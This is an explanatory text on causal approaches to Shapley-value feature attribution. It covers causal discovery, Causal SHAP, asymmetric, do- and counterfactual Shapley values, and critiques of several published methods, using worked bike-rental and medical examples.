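Experts who cannot draw every arrow can often still put groups of features in causal order. Bucur (2025), in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, does this for the real bike-rental data, placing the long-term trend first, then two features that encode the time of year, and then temperature, "feels like" temperature, wind speed and humidity. Arrows may run from an earlier group to a later one but not back. This order fixes the possible direction of an arrow for 14 of the 21 feature pairs and leaves it open for the seven pairs within groups.

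The analyst has to say why the features inside a group are associated, but doesn't have to order them. Suppose mild days tend to be humid. If a hidden common cause such as a weather front produces both, setting the temperature leaves the humidity at its usual level for the time of year. If temperature and humidity influence each other, causal Shapley values treat setting the temperature like observing it, so the expected humidity changes too. Bucur shows that, for two features, a hidden common cause gives the same scores as marginal Shapley values, while mutual influence gives the same scores as conditional ones. In the earlier bike example, where the model uses only temperature, season would score 0 under the first assumption and 40 under the second.

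A large language model can also propose a graph. Its answers draw on what people have written about similar variables, not on the data being analyzed, so an analyst should treat them as unverified expert opinion. Asking the model again is a weak check because it may repeat the same mistake. It is better to compare the proposed graph's arrows with those in a graph that specialists in the field already accept, and count the errors.

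### What data can settle

Learning a causal graph from data is called causal discovery. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) describe a classic method, the PC algorithm. It starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes a line if the two variables are independent in a statistical test, either across all the data or among cases that share the same values of some other variables. It then looks for colliders, which determine where some of the arrowheads belong.

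In the blood-test example, breakfast and diabetes are independent, so the algorithm deletes the line between them. Each still has a line to glucose. If glucose passed an effect from one to the other, or caused both, breakfast and diabetes would be associated in the full data. They are not, so both arrows must point into glucose.

Most arrows are harder to settle. Suppose that season affects temperature and temperature affects the demand for heating, with no other links. Season and heating demand are then associated, but independent among days with the same temperature. Three graphs fit this pattern equally well:

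- season → temperature → heating
- season ← temperature → heating
- season ← temperature ← heating

More data of the same kind would not help, because each graph can produce exactly the same distribution. The PC algorithm therefore returns two lines without arrowheads. Outside knowledge can determine the directions. Warm weather does not change the season, so the first line must point from season to temperature. Only the first graph in the list has that arrow, so the direction of the second line is settled too.

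The PC algorithm also assumes that effects never cancel out exactly, a condition known as faithfulness. If a drug raised blood pressure directly by as much as it lowered it through weight loss, the data would show no association, and the algorithm would delete a real causal link. It also assumes there are no hidden common causes. If a hidden factor makes two features move together, the algorithm may draw an arrow between them even though neither causes the other, and credit will then pass along that arrow in any scores computed from the graph.

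With stronger assumptions, an algorithm can determine the direction of more arrows. DirectLiNGAM, which Martin and Haufe used for cc-Shapley, makes assumptions that allow it to return a fully directed graph. Bucur mentions a study by Wang, Zhang and Fu that used DirectLiNGAM to compute causal Shapley values for the performance of a tunnel-boring machine.

Experiments are more reliable where they are possible. Sani and colleagues cite a study in which Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial skin-cancer classifier on the same images with and without violet highlighting. The highlighting significantly affected how likely the classifier was to call a lesion cancerous. Because only the highlighting differed, the researchers did not need to infer the causal arrow from highlighting to the classifier's output from associations.

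### Causal SHAP

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, use causal discovery to compute attributions without an expert's graph. Their opening example is lung cancer. Ordinary SHAP treats smoking, BMI and a genetic variant as if each acted on the disease directly. Medical research suggests that smoking and BMI are intermediate causes, which pass on the effects of factors further back. Causal SHAP tries to take such links into account in five steps:

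1. The PC algorithm learns a graph of the features and the real outcome.
2. A method called IDA estimates the strength of each arrow by regression. Where PC has left a line without an arrowhead, IDA considers the different graphs that fit, and Causal SHAP averages the estimates.
3. For each feature $i$, the method multiplies the strengths along every path to the outcome and adds up the paths. This gives the feature's total effect, $W_i$.
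4. The value function sets the known features by intervention and draws the unknown ones from their causes in the graph, using linear regression with normal noise.
5. The method multiplies each feature's Shapley value by its share of the total effects, $\gamma_i = |W_i| / \sum_j |W_j|$. It then multiplies all the scores by one common factor so that they add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

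The reweighting mixes effects on the model's output, traced in step 4, with effects on the real outcome, measured by the shares in step 5. The choice of value function was supposed to keep the two separate. A feature with no path to the outcome always scores zero, even if the model relies on it heavily, so a developer looking for that kind of mistake would miss it.

The final rescaling can even reverse the signs. For example, the model $f = X_1 + 4X_2$ has two independent features that affect the real outcome with the same strengths, 1 and 4. In one case, $X_1$ is 6 above its mean and $X_2$ is 1.25 below. Their Shapley values are +6 and −5, and the prediction is 1 above the baseline. Multiplying these values by the features' shares, 0.2 and 0.8, gives 1.2 and −4. These add up to −2.8 instead of 1, so the method divides both by −2.8, which gives about −0.4 for $X_1$, although it raised the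 prediction, and +1.4 for $X_2$, although it lowered it.

Ng and colleagues prove that, before rescaling, a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. They state that this also holds after rescaling, but it fails in the same example. If the model gave $X_1$ slightly more weight, so that its contribution rose from 6 to 7, its final score would fall from −0.4 to about −1.1.

#### Tests of Causal SHAP

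Ng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated datasets and two real ones. In the first simulation, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee, which has no effect on the disease. The PC algorithm recovered this causal graph. They used ordinary SHAP on the features without coffee as the "ground truth". Kernel SHAP in the table is a widely used version of ordinary SHAP.

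| Feature | Reference | Causal SHAP | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Coffee | left out | 0 | 1.95 |

The paper reports a root mean squared error of 0.017 for Causal SHAP, against 1.64 for the next best of the six methods. But for five of the methods, the published figures match the sum of the squared errors. The correct values for the best two would be about 0.09 and 0.90, which leaves their order unchanged. The reference values are a bigger problem because they favour any method that gives coffee a score of zero. Kernel SHAP's score of 1.95 for coffee would be wrong about what causes the disease, but it may correctly show that the model uses coffee as a stand-in for smoking and stress.

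In the second simulation, diet and sleep affect BMI, which affects both cardiovascular risk and mental health. Causal SHAP gave mental health a score of zero and again had the lowest error, but it was further from the reference than in the first simulation, with sleep scoring 2.24 instead of 3.64. The error calculation covered only diet and sleep, leaving out BMI, the only direct cause of cardiovascular risk among these features.

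The real datasets covered irritable bowel syndrome, with 31 features and 368 people, and colorectal cancer, with 21 features and 22,901 people. Nobody knows the true scores for these, so Ng and colleagues used an insertion test. It gives the model one feature after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures how well the model separates people with the disease from those without. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the results were:

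| Dataset | Causal SHAP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Irritable bowel syndrome | 0.8594 ± 0.0227 | 0.8589 ± 0.0244 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.6271 ± 0.0190 | 0.6263 ± 0.0149 |

Causal SHAP's leads of 0.0005 and 0.0008 are much smaller than the variation over five runs, so they are not evidence that it is better. Features can also score well on an insertion test because they help the model predict, whether or not they are causes. The simulations show that the method can remove credit from a non-cause when the graph is right, but not how it performs when the graph is wrong.

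### Allowing for hidden common causes

Sani and colleagues learn a different kind of graph, which includes the model's output and allows for hidden common causes. Their method is for models whose inputs are pixels or other raw data. A single pixel usually has little effect on such a model's output and means nothing to an explainee, so the graph uses features that people can name, such as the shape of a bird's wing.

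People who choose these features can easily overlook one that matters, such as the lighting in a photograph. Leaving out a common cause can hide the effect of a feature that is on the list. In an example by Sani and colleagues, the prediction contains the product $Z_1 Z_3$, and $Z_3$ also affects $Z_1$. If $Z_1$ has its average value in the case being explained, its Shapley value is 0 when the analyst leaves out $Z_3$, but minus half the covariance of the two features when $Z_3$ is included.

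To build the graph, the analyst needs a set of cases with labelled features and the model's prediction for each. An algorithm called FCI then searches for a graph. Like PC, it deletes lines by testing for independence, but its rules for placing arrowheads allow for hidden variables. The analyst also tells it that the prediction cannot cause the features, since a classifier's output doesn't change what is in a photograph. The link between a feature and the prediction can take three forms:

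| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| feature → prediction | The feature is a cause of the prediction |
| feature ↔ prediction | A hidden common cause links them, and the feature is not a cause |
| feature ○→ prediction | The feature may be a cause, but a hidden common cause could also explain the link |

Sani and colleagues first tested this on simulated images of bars, circles and triangles. They built a classifier whose output depended only on vertical and horizontal bars, and left the horizontal bars out of the list of features they gave FCI. Triangles were more common in images with horizontal bars, so they were associated with the prediction without affecting it. FCI correctly marked the vertical bar as a possible cause and linked the triangle to the prediction by a double-headed arrow. That arrow also showed that an important feature was missing from the list.

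They then applied the method to two image classifiers, one that sorted birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy and one that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 75% accuracy. To see how stable the links were, they resampled the bird data 50 times and the X-ray data 100 times and ran FCI on each sample. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were the most stable possible causes of the bird classifier's output. For the X-ray classifier, the most stable possible causes were effusion (fluid around the lung), infiltration and atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung). LIME and SHAP could only highlight regions of the image, so the explainee could not tell from them whether a wing's shape or its pattern mattered.

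These results are plausible, but nobody knows the true graphs. In the X-ray data, all 120 images without pneumonia came from reports with no findings, so every labelled finding occurred only in the pneumonia images. This could create associations that would not appear among ordinary patients. Resampling does not detect such problems, because it measures how much the graph depends on chance in the sample, and a flaw in how the data were selected can produce the same wrong arrow in every resample.

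The method also needs labelled features, and Sani and colleagues found no automatic technique that produced suitable ones. It fails if one variable exactly determines another. In the bike example, a forecast of 50 always means a temperature of 0.5. Temperature cannot vary among days with the same forecast, so the algorithm would find it independent of season and might delete a real link between the two. The graph also describes the classifier's behaviour in general and gives no scores for a single prediction. An analyst can use it to decide which features belong in an attribution, but still has to compute the attribution.

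### Intervals when the functions are unknown

Even a correct graph may not be enough to answer a question about a particular case. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (posted online in 2013) explains that different sets of structural functions can fit the same graph and the same probabilities, yet give different answers about what would have happened. The analyst can then report the range of possible answers instead of a single number.

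*Divide and Conquer for Causal Computation* (Bjøru, Cabañas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a study of a drug in 700 patients. The survival rate was 53.8% among untreated patients and 67.7% among treated patients. The graph has a single arrow, from treatment to survival, and no hidden common cause. The task is to find the probability that an untreated patient who died would have survived with the drug.

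The answer depends on how common each of four types of patient is. The data allow any mixture between these two extremes:

| Type of patient | If the drug never kills | At the other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Dies with or without the drug | 32.3% | 0% |
| Survives only with the drug | 13.9% | 46.2% |
| Survives only without the drug | 0% | 32.3% |
| Survives with or without the drug | 53.8% | 21.5% |

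Both columns reproduce the observed survival rates. Without the drug, 46.2% of patients die. If the drug never kills anyone, it would have saved 13.9 of those 46.2 percentage points, or 30.1% of the patients who die without it. At the other extreme, it would have saved all of them. The data therefore show only that the probability lies between 30.1% and 100%. If doctors know that the drug never kills, the probability is exactly 30.1%. An assumption about the functions can narrow the interval more than data from any number of additional patients.

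Such intervals quickly become hard to compute as the number of causes grows. An outcome with one yes-or-no cause has four response types, as in the table, but an outcome with three has 256. The method of Bjøru and colleagues searches for the extreme mixtures and reports the lowest and highest answers it finds. If the search stops early, the interval is too narrow. In one test with 4,096 response types, the method found on average only 9% of the true interval within a minute. An explainee would mistake the narrow interval for precision unless told that the search was incomplete.

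Ignoring a hidden common cause can also make an interval too narrow. In *Causal computations in Semi Markovian Structural Causal Models using divide and conquer*, Bjøru, Cabañas and colleagues (2025) generated 500 random distributions for three variables, two of which shared a hidden cause. They computed intervals for the probability that one of these two was both necessary and sufficient for the other. The correct intervals had an average width of 0.47. Leaving out the hidden cause reduced the average width to 0.40, but only about 14% of the resulting intervals contained the whole correct interval, and about two thirds lay strictly inside it. Keeping the hidden cause in the model and adding experimental data on the effect in question narrowed the correct intervals to 0.36 on average.

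*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to explaining a classifier's output. The framework joins a causal model of named concepts, a function that turns the concepts into input data such as an image, and the classifier itself. The analyst changes a concept, passes the change through all three parts, and computes the probability that the prediction would have been different. The result is one number if the causal model is fully specified and an interval if it is partially specified. This version of the framework again assumes that the concepts have no hidden common causes. It also depends on a realistic function from concepts to images, which can introduce further errors.

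### What to record beside the explanation

An attribution based on a causal graph is only as reliable as its arrows, and a bar chart does not show where they came from. The analyst should therefore keep a record of each link, including the links left out. For the bike data, part of it might look like this:

| Link | Source | Confidence | What changes if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season → temperature | General knowledge | Practically certain | Season loses its credit for acting through temperature |
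| Temperature and humidity, order unknown | Assumed hidden common cause | Low | The two features share the credit differently |
| No hidden cause of season and temperature | Assumption | High | Season may get credit that belongs to the hidden cause |

The record for an arrow learned from data should include the algorithm, its assumptions, and the share of resampled datasets in which the arrow appeared. It should also indicate if the algorithm could not determine the arrow's direction, even if the analyst later chose one.

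To fill in the last column, the analyst recomputes the scores with the doubtful link changed. Bucur cites Banerjee and colleagues' study of socioeconomic conditions and the spread of COVID-19, which considered three plausible partial graphs. If a feature's score keeps the same sign and roughly the same size under every plausible graph, the disagreement about the arrows matters little for that score. Otherwise, the explainee should see the range of scores and the link that causes it.

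## Computing attributions that follow causal links between features

An analyst who has a causal graph of the features can build it into the scores by changing the value function. Causal Shapley values use the one that Heskes and colleagues proposed:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

The analyst sets the features in $S$ by intervention, lets the other features follow from their causes in the graph, and averages the model's output. Unlike marginal averaging, this method intervenes on the real-world quantities that the inputs represent. The rest of the Shapley formula stays the same, so the scores still add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

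### The bike example in full

On the day in question, the season is 1, the temperature is 0.5 and the forecast is 50 above average. Only one of the four values of $v$ differs from the marginal calculation. When only the season is known, the temperature now averages 0.8, so $v$ is 80 instead of 0.

| Order of revealing | Season's contribution | Temperature's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Season, then temperature | 80 − 0 = 80 | 50 − 80 = −30 |
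| Temperature, then season | 50 − 50 = 0 | 50 − 0 = 50 |
| Average | +40 | +10 |

The averages are the symmetric causal Shapley values, which weight every order equally. Asymmetric causal Shapley values keep only the orders in which causes come before their effects. That leaves only the first row, which gives season +80 and temperature −30. Both pairs of values add up to 50.

The asymmetric pair is easy to interpret. The time of year raised the forecast by 80, and the day being cool for the season lowered it by 30, which is what the manager in the first section wanted to know. The symmetric pair gives the season credit that it did not get in the marginal scores, but the +10 for temperature is harder to interpret because it is the average of two comparisons, one with the whole year (+50) and one with the season (−30).

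Another day falls in the cold part of the year, with $x_1 = -1$ and the same temperature of 0.5. The expected temperature for that season is −0.8, so the day is unusually warm. When only the season is known, $v$ is −80.

| Day | Marginal | Symmetric causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm season, cool for the time of year | 0, +50 | +40, +10 | +80, −30 |
| Cold season, warm for the time of year | 0, +50 | −40, +90 | −80, +130 |

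The season's score comes first in each cell. The marginal scores are the same on both days because the model uses only the temperature. Heskes and colleagues object to this, citing norm theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped develop. According to the theory, people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal in the circumstances, and a temperature that is normal in one season is abnormal in another.

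### What changes when the arrow changes

Reversing the causal arrow makes no sense in the bike example, so Heskes and colleagues use a hotel example instead. The numbers and the formula $f = 100\,X_2$ stay the same, but $X_2$ is now the season, $X_1$ the temperature and $f$ the forecast of hotel occupancy. Setting the temperature does not change the season, so $v$ is 0 when only $X_1$ is known. The temperature gets an attribution of 0 and the season gets +50.

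Their example for the remaining cases is a model that predicts hours of sleep from sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night, and ignores obesity. Obesity again scores 0 if a genetic predisposition causes both conditions, and gets half the credit if each condition worsens the other.

| Link between $X_1$ (ignored) and $X_2$ (read) | Marginal | Symmetric conditional | Symmetric causal | Asymmetric causal |
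|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 \rightarrow X_2$ | 0, +50 | +40, +10 | +40, +10 | +80, −30 |
| $X_2 \rightarrow X_1$ | 0, +50 | +40, +10 | 0, +50 | 0, +50 |
| Hidden common cause | 0, +50 | +40, +10 | 0, +50 | 0, +50 |
| Mutual influence | 0, +50 | +40, +10 | +40, +10 | +40, +10 |

All four rows share the same data distribution and formula, so the marginal and symmetric conditional scores are the same in every row. The causal scores vary only because the analyst supplies different causal assumptions. The ignored feature can score 0, 40 or 80 depending on the row, and testing the model's accuracy would not reveal that the analyst had picked the wrong row.

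### Direct and indirect effects

The causal value function also allows the analyst to split each score into a direct and an indirect effect. Take a feature $i$ in one particular order, and let $S$ be the features before it. The feature contributes $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Heskes and colleagues insert an intermediate quantity between these two values:

$$m = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_{\text{later}}) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

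To compute $m$, the analyst puts the feature's value into the model but leaves the later features as they were before the intervention on $i$. The contribution then falls into two parts:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \underbrace{[m - v(S)]}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{[v(S \cup \{i\}) - m]}_{\text{indirect}}$$

If season comes first in the bike example, entering its value in the formula changes nothing, because the formula does not contain season. So $m$ is 0, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 80. If season comes second, both effects are 0. Averaged over the two orders, season has an indirect effect of 40 and no direct effect. Temperature has no effect on season, so its whole score of +10 is direct.

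Season has both kinds of effect if the formula is instead $20\,X_1 + 100\,X_2$, perhaps because tourists come in summer whatever the weather. The forecast for the same day is then 70.

| Feature | Marginal | Causal: direct | Causal: indirect | Conditional: direct | Conditional: indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season | 20 | 20 | 40 | 16 | 40 |
| Temperature | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The marginal scores have no indirect part. The conditional scores are slightly wrong if read causally. Observing a temperature of 0.5 raises the best guess for the season to 0.4, which adds 8 in this formula. Temperature comes first in half of the orders, so it receives 4 for an effect on the season that it does not have. This mistake was not visible with the original formula, where the symmetric conditional and causal scores happened to agree.

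When a feature acts through several others, the indirect part of its attribution does not show how much of the effect went along each path. Shapley Flow shows this by scoring the arrows of the causal graph instead of the features.

### Crediting root causes

The idea of restricting the orders comes from Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. They replace the plain average over orders with a weighted one:

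$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{before}_\pi(i) \cup \{i\}) - v(\text{before}_\pi(i))\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is an order, $\text{before}_\pi(i)$ is the set of features that precede $i$ in it, and the weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1. Equal weights give ordinary Shapley values. To favour root causes, the analyst gives weight only to orders in which every known cause precedes its effects. Putting effects before their causes instead favours immediate causes. An analyst who knows only that age comes before education can still rule out some orders and weight the rest equally.

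Unequal weights break the symmetry rule of ordinary Shapley values, which requires two features to receive the same score if they always change the expected prediction by the same amount. Frye and colleagues argue that this rule is often undesirable. Suppose a loan model receives an applicant's date of birth and her age, which a clerk calculated from it. The two carry the same information, so symmetry divides the attribution equally, but the person receiving the explanation might prefer to assign all of it to the date of birth. The other Shapley rules still hold, including the requirement that scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

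Frye and colleagues tried this on US census data with a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orderings. Averaged over many people, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, and accounted for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex is associated with marital status, occupation and working hours, and under the new ordering it is credited with contributions that would otherwise be attributed to those features.

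The reverse order can test for discrimination. In a simulated college, women applied more often to the more competitive department, and the college treated men and women alike within each department. In a second version, men also received more referrals, which the data did not record. Frye and colleagues revealed the department before the applicant's gender, so gender got credit only for what it added to the department. Gender's score was zero in the fair college and above zero in the unfair one, while its ordinary Shapley value was nonzero in both.

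This test may fail outside the simulation, because Frye and colleagues use conditional averaging. If stronger applicants also prefer the competitive department, department choice is a collider, caused by both gender and ability. Among applicants to the same department, gender would then be associated with test scores. Gender could therefore receive a non-zero attribution even if the model uses only department and test score.

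Conditional averaging causes a similar problem when features share a hidden common cause. If a genetic predisposition causes both obesity and apnoea, neither has to come first, so Frye and colleagues' method uses both orders and gives +40 and +10. Heskes and colleagues point out that obesity then receives credit for an effect it does not have. Restricting the orders and intervening on the features are separate choices, and asymmetric causal Shapley values combine them.

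#### An arrow with no effect

Asymmetric scores can also jump when the analyst adds an arrow that makes no difference to the data. Heskes and colleagues show this with the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes" and 0 otherwise. Each feature is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so the baseline is ½.

When the prediction is 1, only the second feature revealed changes the expected prediction, as with the staircase switches, so each feature scores ¼ on average. If the analyst then draws an arrow of strength zero from $X_1$ to $X_2$, the features are still independent and the symmetric causal scores both stay at ¼. The asymmetric scores become 0 for $X_1$ and ½ for $X_2$, because only the order that starts with $X_1$ remains.

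In simulations with trained neural networks, the symmetric causal scores of the two features moved apart gradually as the dependence between them grew. The asymmetric scores were already far apart at zero dependence. The arrow could represent an order in time, which may be real even when the effect is not, but the jump in scores when the arrow is added is a practical problem if the arrow comes from causal discovery, since a weak link may appear in one sample and not in the next. The jump also requires an interaction between the features. In the bike formula, the asymmetric scores approach the marginal ones smoothly as the effect of season on temperature shrinks.

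Psychological research does not settle whether people would find symmetric or asymmetric values more natural. Heskes and colleagues cite one line of work in which people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which resembles averaging over orders, and another in which people credit the root cause when events follow one another in time. They suggest using asymmetric values when the temporal order is clear and symmetric values when the graph may be wrong.

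### Computing the scores from a partial graph

Analysts can rarely draw a complete graph, so Heskes and colleagues designed their procedure for a causal chain graph. This is a partial graph of the kind introduced in the previous section, with a causal order between groups of features and a stated reason for the associations within each group. To estimate $v(S)$, the procedure does the following:

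1. Fix the features in $S$ at their values in the case.
2. Go through the groups in causal order, and draw values for the unknown features in each group, given the groups that precede it.
3. If the features in the group share a hidden cause, ignore the known features in the same group when drawing the unknown ones. If they influence one another, take the known ones into account.
4. Run the model on the completed case, repeat many times and average the outputs.

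The published pseudocode differs from the theorem behind it in one detail, the sampling of features that share a hidden common cause. The pseudocode lets the analyst draw the unknown features in such a group independently, but the theorem requires drawing them jointly, because a hidden cause still links two features when nobody has intervened on either. This does not affect a model that adds up its features, but it could affect one in which features interact.

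For the real bike rentals, Heskes and colleagues trained a model built from decision trees on 80% of the days and explained its predictions for the rest. They kept the causal order from trend to time of year to weather, assumed that the time-of-year features shared a hidden common cause and that the weather features influenced each other, and sampled the unknown features from a multivariate normal distribution. Causal scores varied over a much wider range than marginal scores for season, and over a much narrower range for temperature.

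On the October and December days with nearly equal temperatures, the asymmetric scores attributed the predictions mostly to season, while the symmetric causal scores attributed them to both season and temperature. The asymmetric scores were almost the same with conditional averaging as with interventions, so the choice of feature orders mattered much more here than the choice between those two methods.

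A causal graph changes attributions little if the features depend only weakly on one another. In the same paper's analysis of Alzheimer's disease data, the marginal and symmetric causal scores were quite similar because the dependencies were weak, though the asymmetric scores shifted credit towards a genetic risk factor at the start of the causal order. Bucur, a co-author of that paper, recommends using causal information whenever at least part of a graph is available, but an analyst can first check whether the features are associated strongly enough for it to matter.

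Software exists for both kinds of score. In the package that *shapr* (2025) describes, the user specifies a partial causal order and, for causal Shapley values, whether there are hidden causes in each group.

### Computing cost

Causal Shapley values take about as much computation as conditional ones, according to Heskes and colleagues, and can take considerably more than marginal ones. For marginal values, the analyst can take the unknown features' values straight from the data, but the other two kinds require a model of how those values depend on the known features. The number of sets $S$ also doubles with each added feature, from 128 for the seven bike features to over a million for 20. Most programs therefore approximate the Shapley values by sampling some of the orders.

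The graph can make some of this work unnecessary. In the bike example, $v$ is 50 when the temperature is known, and adding the season doesn't change it because season affects the forecast only through temperature. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that removes such redundant features from a set and checks whether the program has already computed the value. In larger random graphs with one tenth of the possible arrows, only about 10% of the sets needed a separate calculation. Explaining one case with 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders took about 21 minutes instead of 26.

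Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, go further and group all the sets into classes whose members must have the same value. Their algorithm finds every class without listing every set, evaluates each class once and computes the exact scores. The number of classes depends on the graph and ranges from about the number of features to the number of sets. Across 156 real datasets, there were often far fewer classes than sets. They learned the graphs from the data and treated them as true, so the experiments measure how much computation the algorithm saves, not whether the causal scores are right.

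Neither method reduces computation if every feature has its own arrow to the output, which is usually the case when explaining a model that uses all the features in the graph. Parafita and colleagues reply that developers should seldom give a model every available feature, since some may not cause the outcome. But an analyst explaining an existing model cannot choose its features. The methods are more likely to reduce computation when the scores explain a real outcome with only a few direct causes.

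### When data are enough

Real outcomes are the subject of do-Shapley values, which Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*. The value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

If $Y$ is a model's prediction, this is the causal Shapley value again. But $Y$ may also be an outcome with no known formula. The paper's example is a video-streaming company that wants to know how sales calls, discounts and reported bugs contribute to keeping customers. The company has only records of what happened, so it cannot choose values for its customers and observe the result, as it could with a model.

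Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only scores that meet four requirements. The scores must add up to the expected outcome when all the features are set to their values, minus the average outcome. A feature with no causal effect must score zero, and features with equal causal effects must score the same. Finally, the scores of any group of features must approximate the group's joint effect as closely as possible, in a weighted least-squares sense. Someone who wants to credit root causes would reject the equal-scores requirement, so the proof does not settle the choice between symmetric and asymmetric scores.

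Records are sufficient only if the effect of each intervention is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the distribution of the data together determine it. Suppose that obesity worsens apnoea and that a hidden genetic factor contributes to both. The data show the combined association of 0.8 but not how much of it comes from the arrow from obesity to apnoea. With $x_1 = 1$ and the formula $100\,X_2$, obesity's symmetric score would be 40 if the arrow accounted for all of the association, 15 if it accounted for 0.3 of the 0.8, and 0 if it accounted for none.

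Checking every set of features separately would take too long, so Jung and colleagues give a condition that an analyst can check quickly in the graph. The scores are identifiable if no variable is linked to one of its direct effects by a hidden common cause, or by a chain of such hidden links. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Witter and colleagues later proved that the scores are identifiable if and only if the effect of intervening on each feature alone is identifiable. For the seven bike features, the analyst needs seven checks instead of 128 and can do them before training anything.

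Estimating the effects is a separate problem, for which Jung and colleagues offer three estimators. One reweights the recorded cases to resemble those the intervention would have produced, another predicts the outcome by regression, and the third combines these two so that an error in one part has less effect on the estimate. They support the estimators with simulations. Parafita and colleagues object that the approach may require a different formula, with its own trained models, for each set of features.

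Their alternative is to train one structural causal model on all the data, using the assumed causal graph, and then simulate every intervention in it. The trained functions need not be the true ones, because every model with the right graph and the right data distribution gives the same answer for an identifiable effect. In 30 repeated simulations, the models that fitted the data better also produced more accurate scores, and a purely linear model did poorly. Any mistake in the graph carries into the method, and errors in one variable's function can spread to the variables it affects. The method also lacks the protection against a badly fitted component that Jung and colleagues' combined estimator provides.

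Do-Shapley values can leave part of a real outcome unexplained. Suppose people hired 65 more bikes than average on the day with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, when 50 was the correct expectation. The do-Shapley values of season and temperature still add up to 50, because they describe what happens on average when interventions set the features to these values. Parafita and colleagues show that the noise can have its own score, here 15, if it is simply added to the outcome and no hidden cause affects both the outcome and a feature. The scores of 40, 10 and 15 then add up to 65, although the 15 is only a label for what the features do not explain.

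### Scores for one particular case

Even when the scores add up correctly, an average effect may be wrong for the case at hand. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, therefore define counterfactual Shapley values, which belong to the highest of Pearl's three levels. They keep everything particular about the case, represented by its noise terms $u$, and ask how the outcome would have differed if some features had taken the values they have in a randomly chosen other case:

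$$v(S) = y - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y_{X'_S}(u)\bigr]$$

Here $y$ is the actual outcome, $X'_S$ are the values from the other case, and $Y_{X'_S}(u)$ is the outcome this case would have had with those values. Each feature's score is its contribution averaged over all orders. If the noise terms are uncertain, the analyst also averages over those that fit the observations.

For the bike forecast, the day's noise is −0.3, and the average forecast for the same day with a random season is −30. The value for season alone is therefore 50 − (−30) = 80. The final scores are +40 and +10, the same as the symmetric causal scores. The two methods always agree when the model and the causal links are linear, because a change in one feature then has the same effect in every case.

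They can disagree when the effect varies from case to case. Lee and colleagues use photographs in which smiling may cause a person's mouth to be open. In this version, with invented numbers, half of the people smile, smiling opens the mouths of 60% of people, and nobody's mouth is open without a smile. A classifier outputs 1 for an open mouth and 0 for a closed one, so the baseline is 0.3. The photograph shows a smiling person with a closed mouth.

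| Feature | Symmetric causal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | +0.15 | 0 |
| Mouth closed | −0.45 | −0.3 |

The causal score for smiling is positive because smiling opens mouths on average. But this person's mouth stayed closed despite the smile and would have been closed without it, so the smile made no difference to the output. The counterfactual score correctly reflects this.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on coloured images of handwritten digits. Colour was strongly associated with the digit, except that every zero was white, so changing a zero's hue had no effect. They trained one classifier on the colour images and another on greyscale copies. Conditional Shapley values were identical for the two classifiers. Interventional Shapley values for hue were correctly 0 for the greyscale classifier, but for the colour classifier they were nonzero even on the white zeros. The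 counterfactual scores were intervals, which always included 0 for the white zeros.

In a second test, Lee and colleagues trained two classifiers to recognise open mouths in photographs of celebrities, one on data reweighted to remove the association with smiling. They computed scores for 20 photographs of each of the four combinations of smiling and open mouth. The signs of the counterfactual scores differed between the classifiers where they expected a difference, but the signs of the other scores generally did not.

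The digit test is more convincing than the photograph test because hue cannot matter for a white digit. The expected answers for the photographs rest on the assumption that smiling can open a mouth but never close one. An interval that includes 0 is weaker evidence than a score of 0, and such intervals will be common because analysts rarely know the structural functions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that computing the scores for larger problems is still difficult.

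### Matching the score to the question

The right variant depends on what the person receiving the explanation is asking and how much the analyst knows about the causes. The last column gives the season and temperature scores for the original day, with the formula $100\,X_2$.

| Shapley values | Question | What the analyst needs besides data | Bike example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | How did the model use its inputs? | The model | 0, +50 |
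| Conditional | What does each fact indicate about the prediction? | The model | +40, +10 |
| Symmetric causal | How much did each fact affect the prediction, including through other facts? | The model, a partial causal order and the reason for associations within groups | +40, +10 |
| Asymmetric causal | How much did the root causes contribute, and what did later facts add? | The same, with more confidence in the order | +80, −30 |
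| do-Shapley | How much does each fact affect the real outcome on average? | A graph in which the effects are identifiable | Depends on actual rentals |
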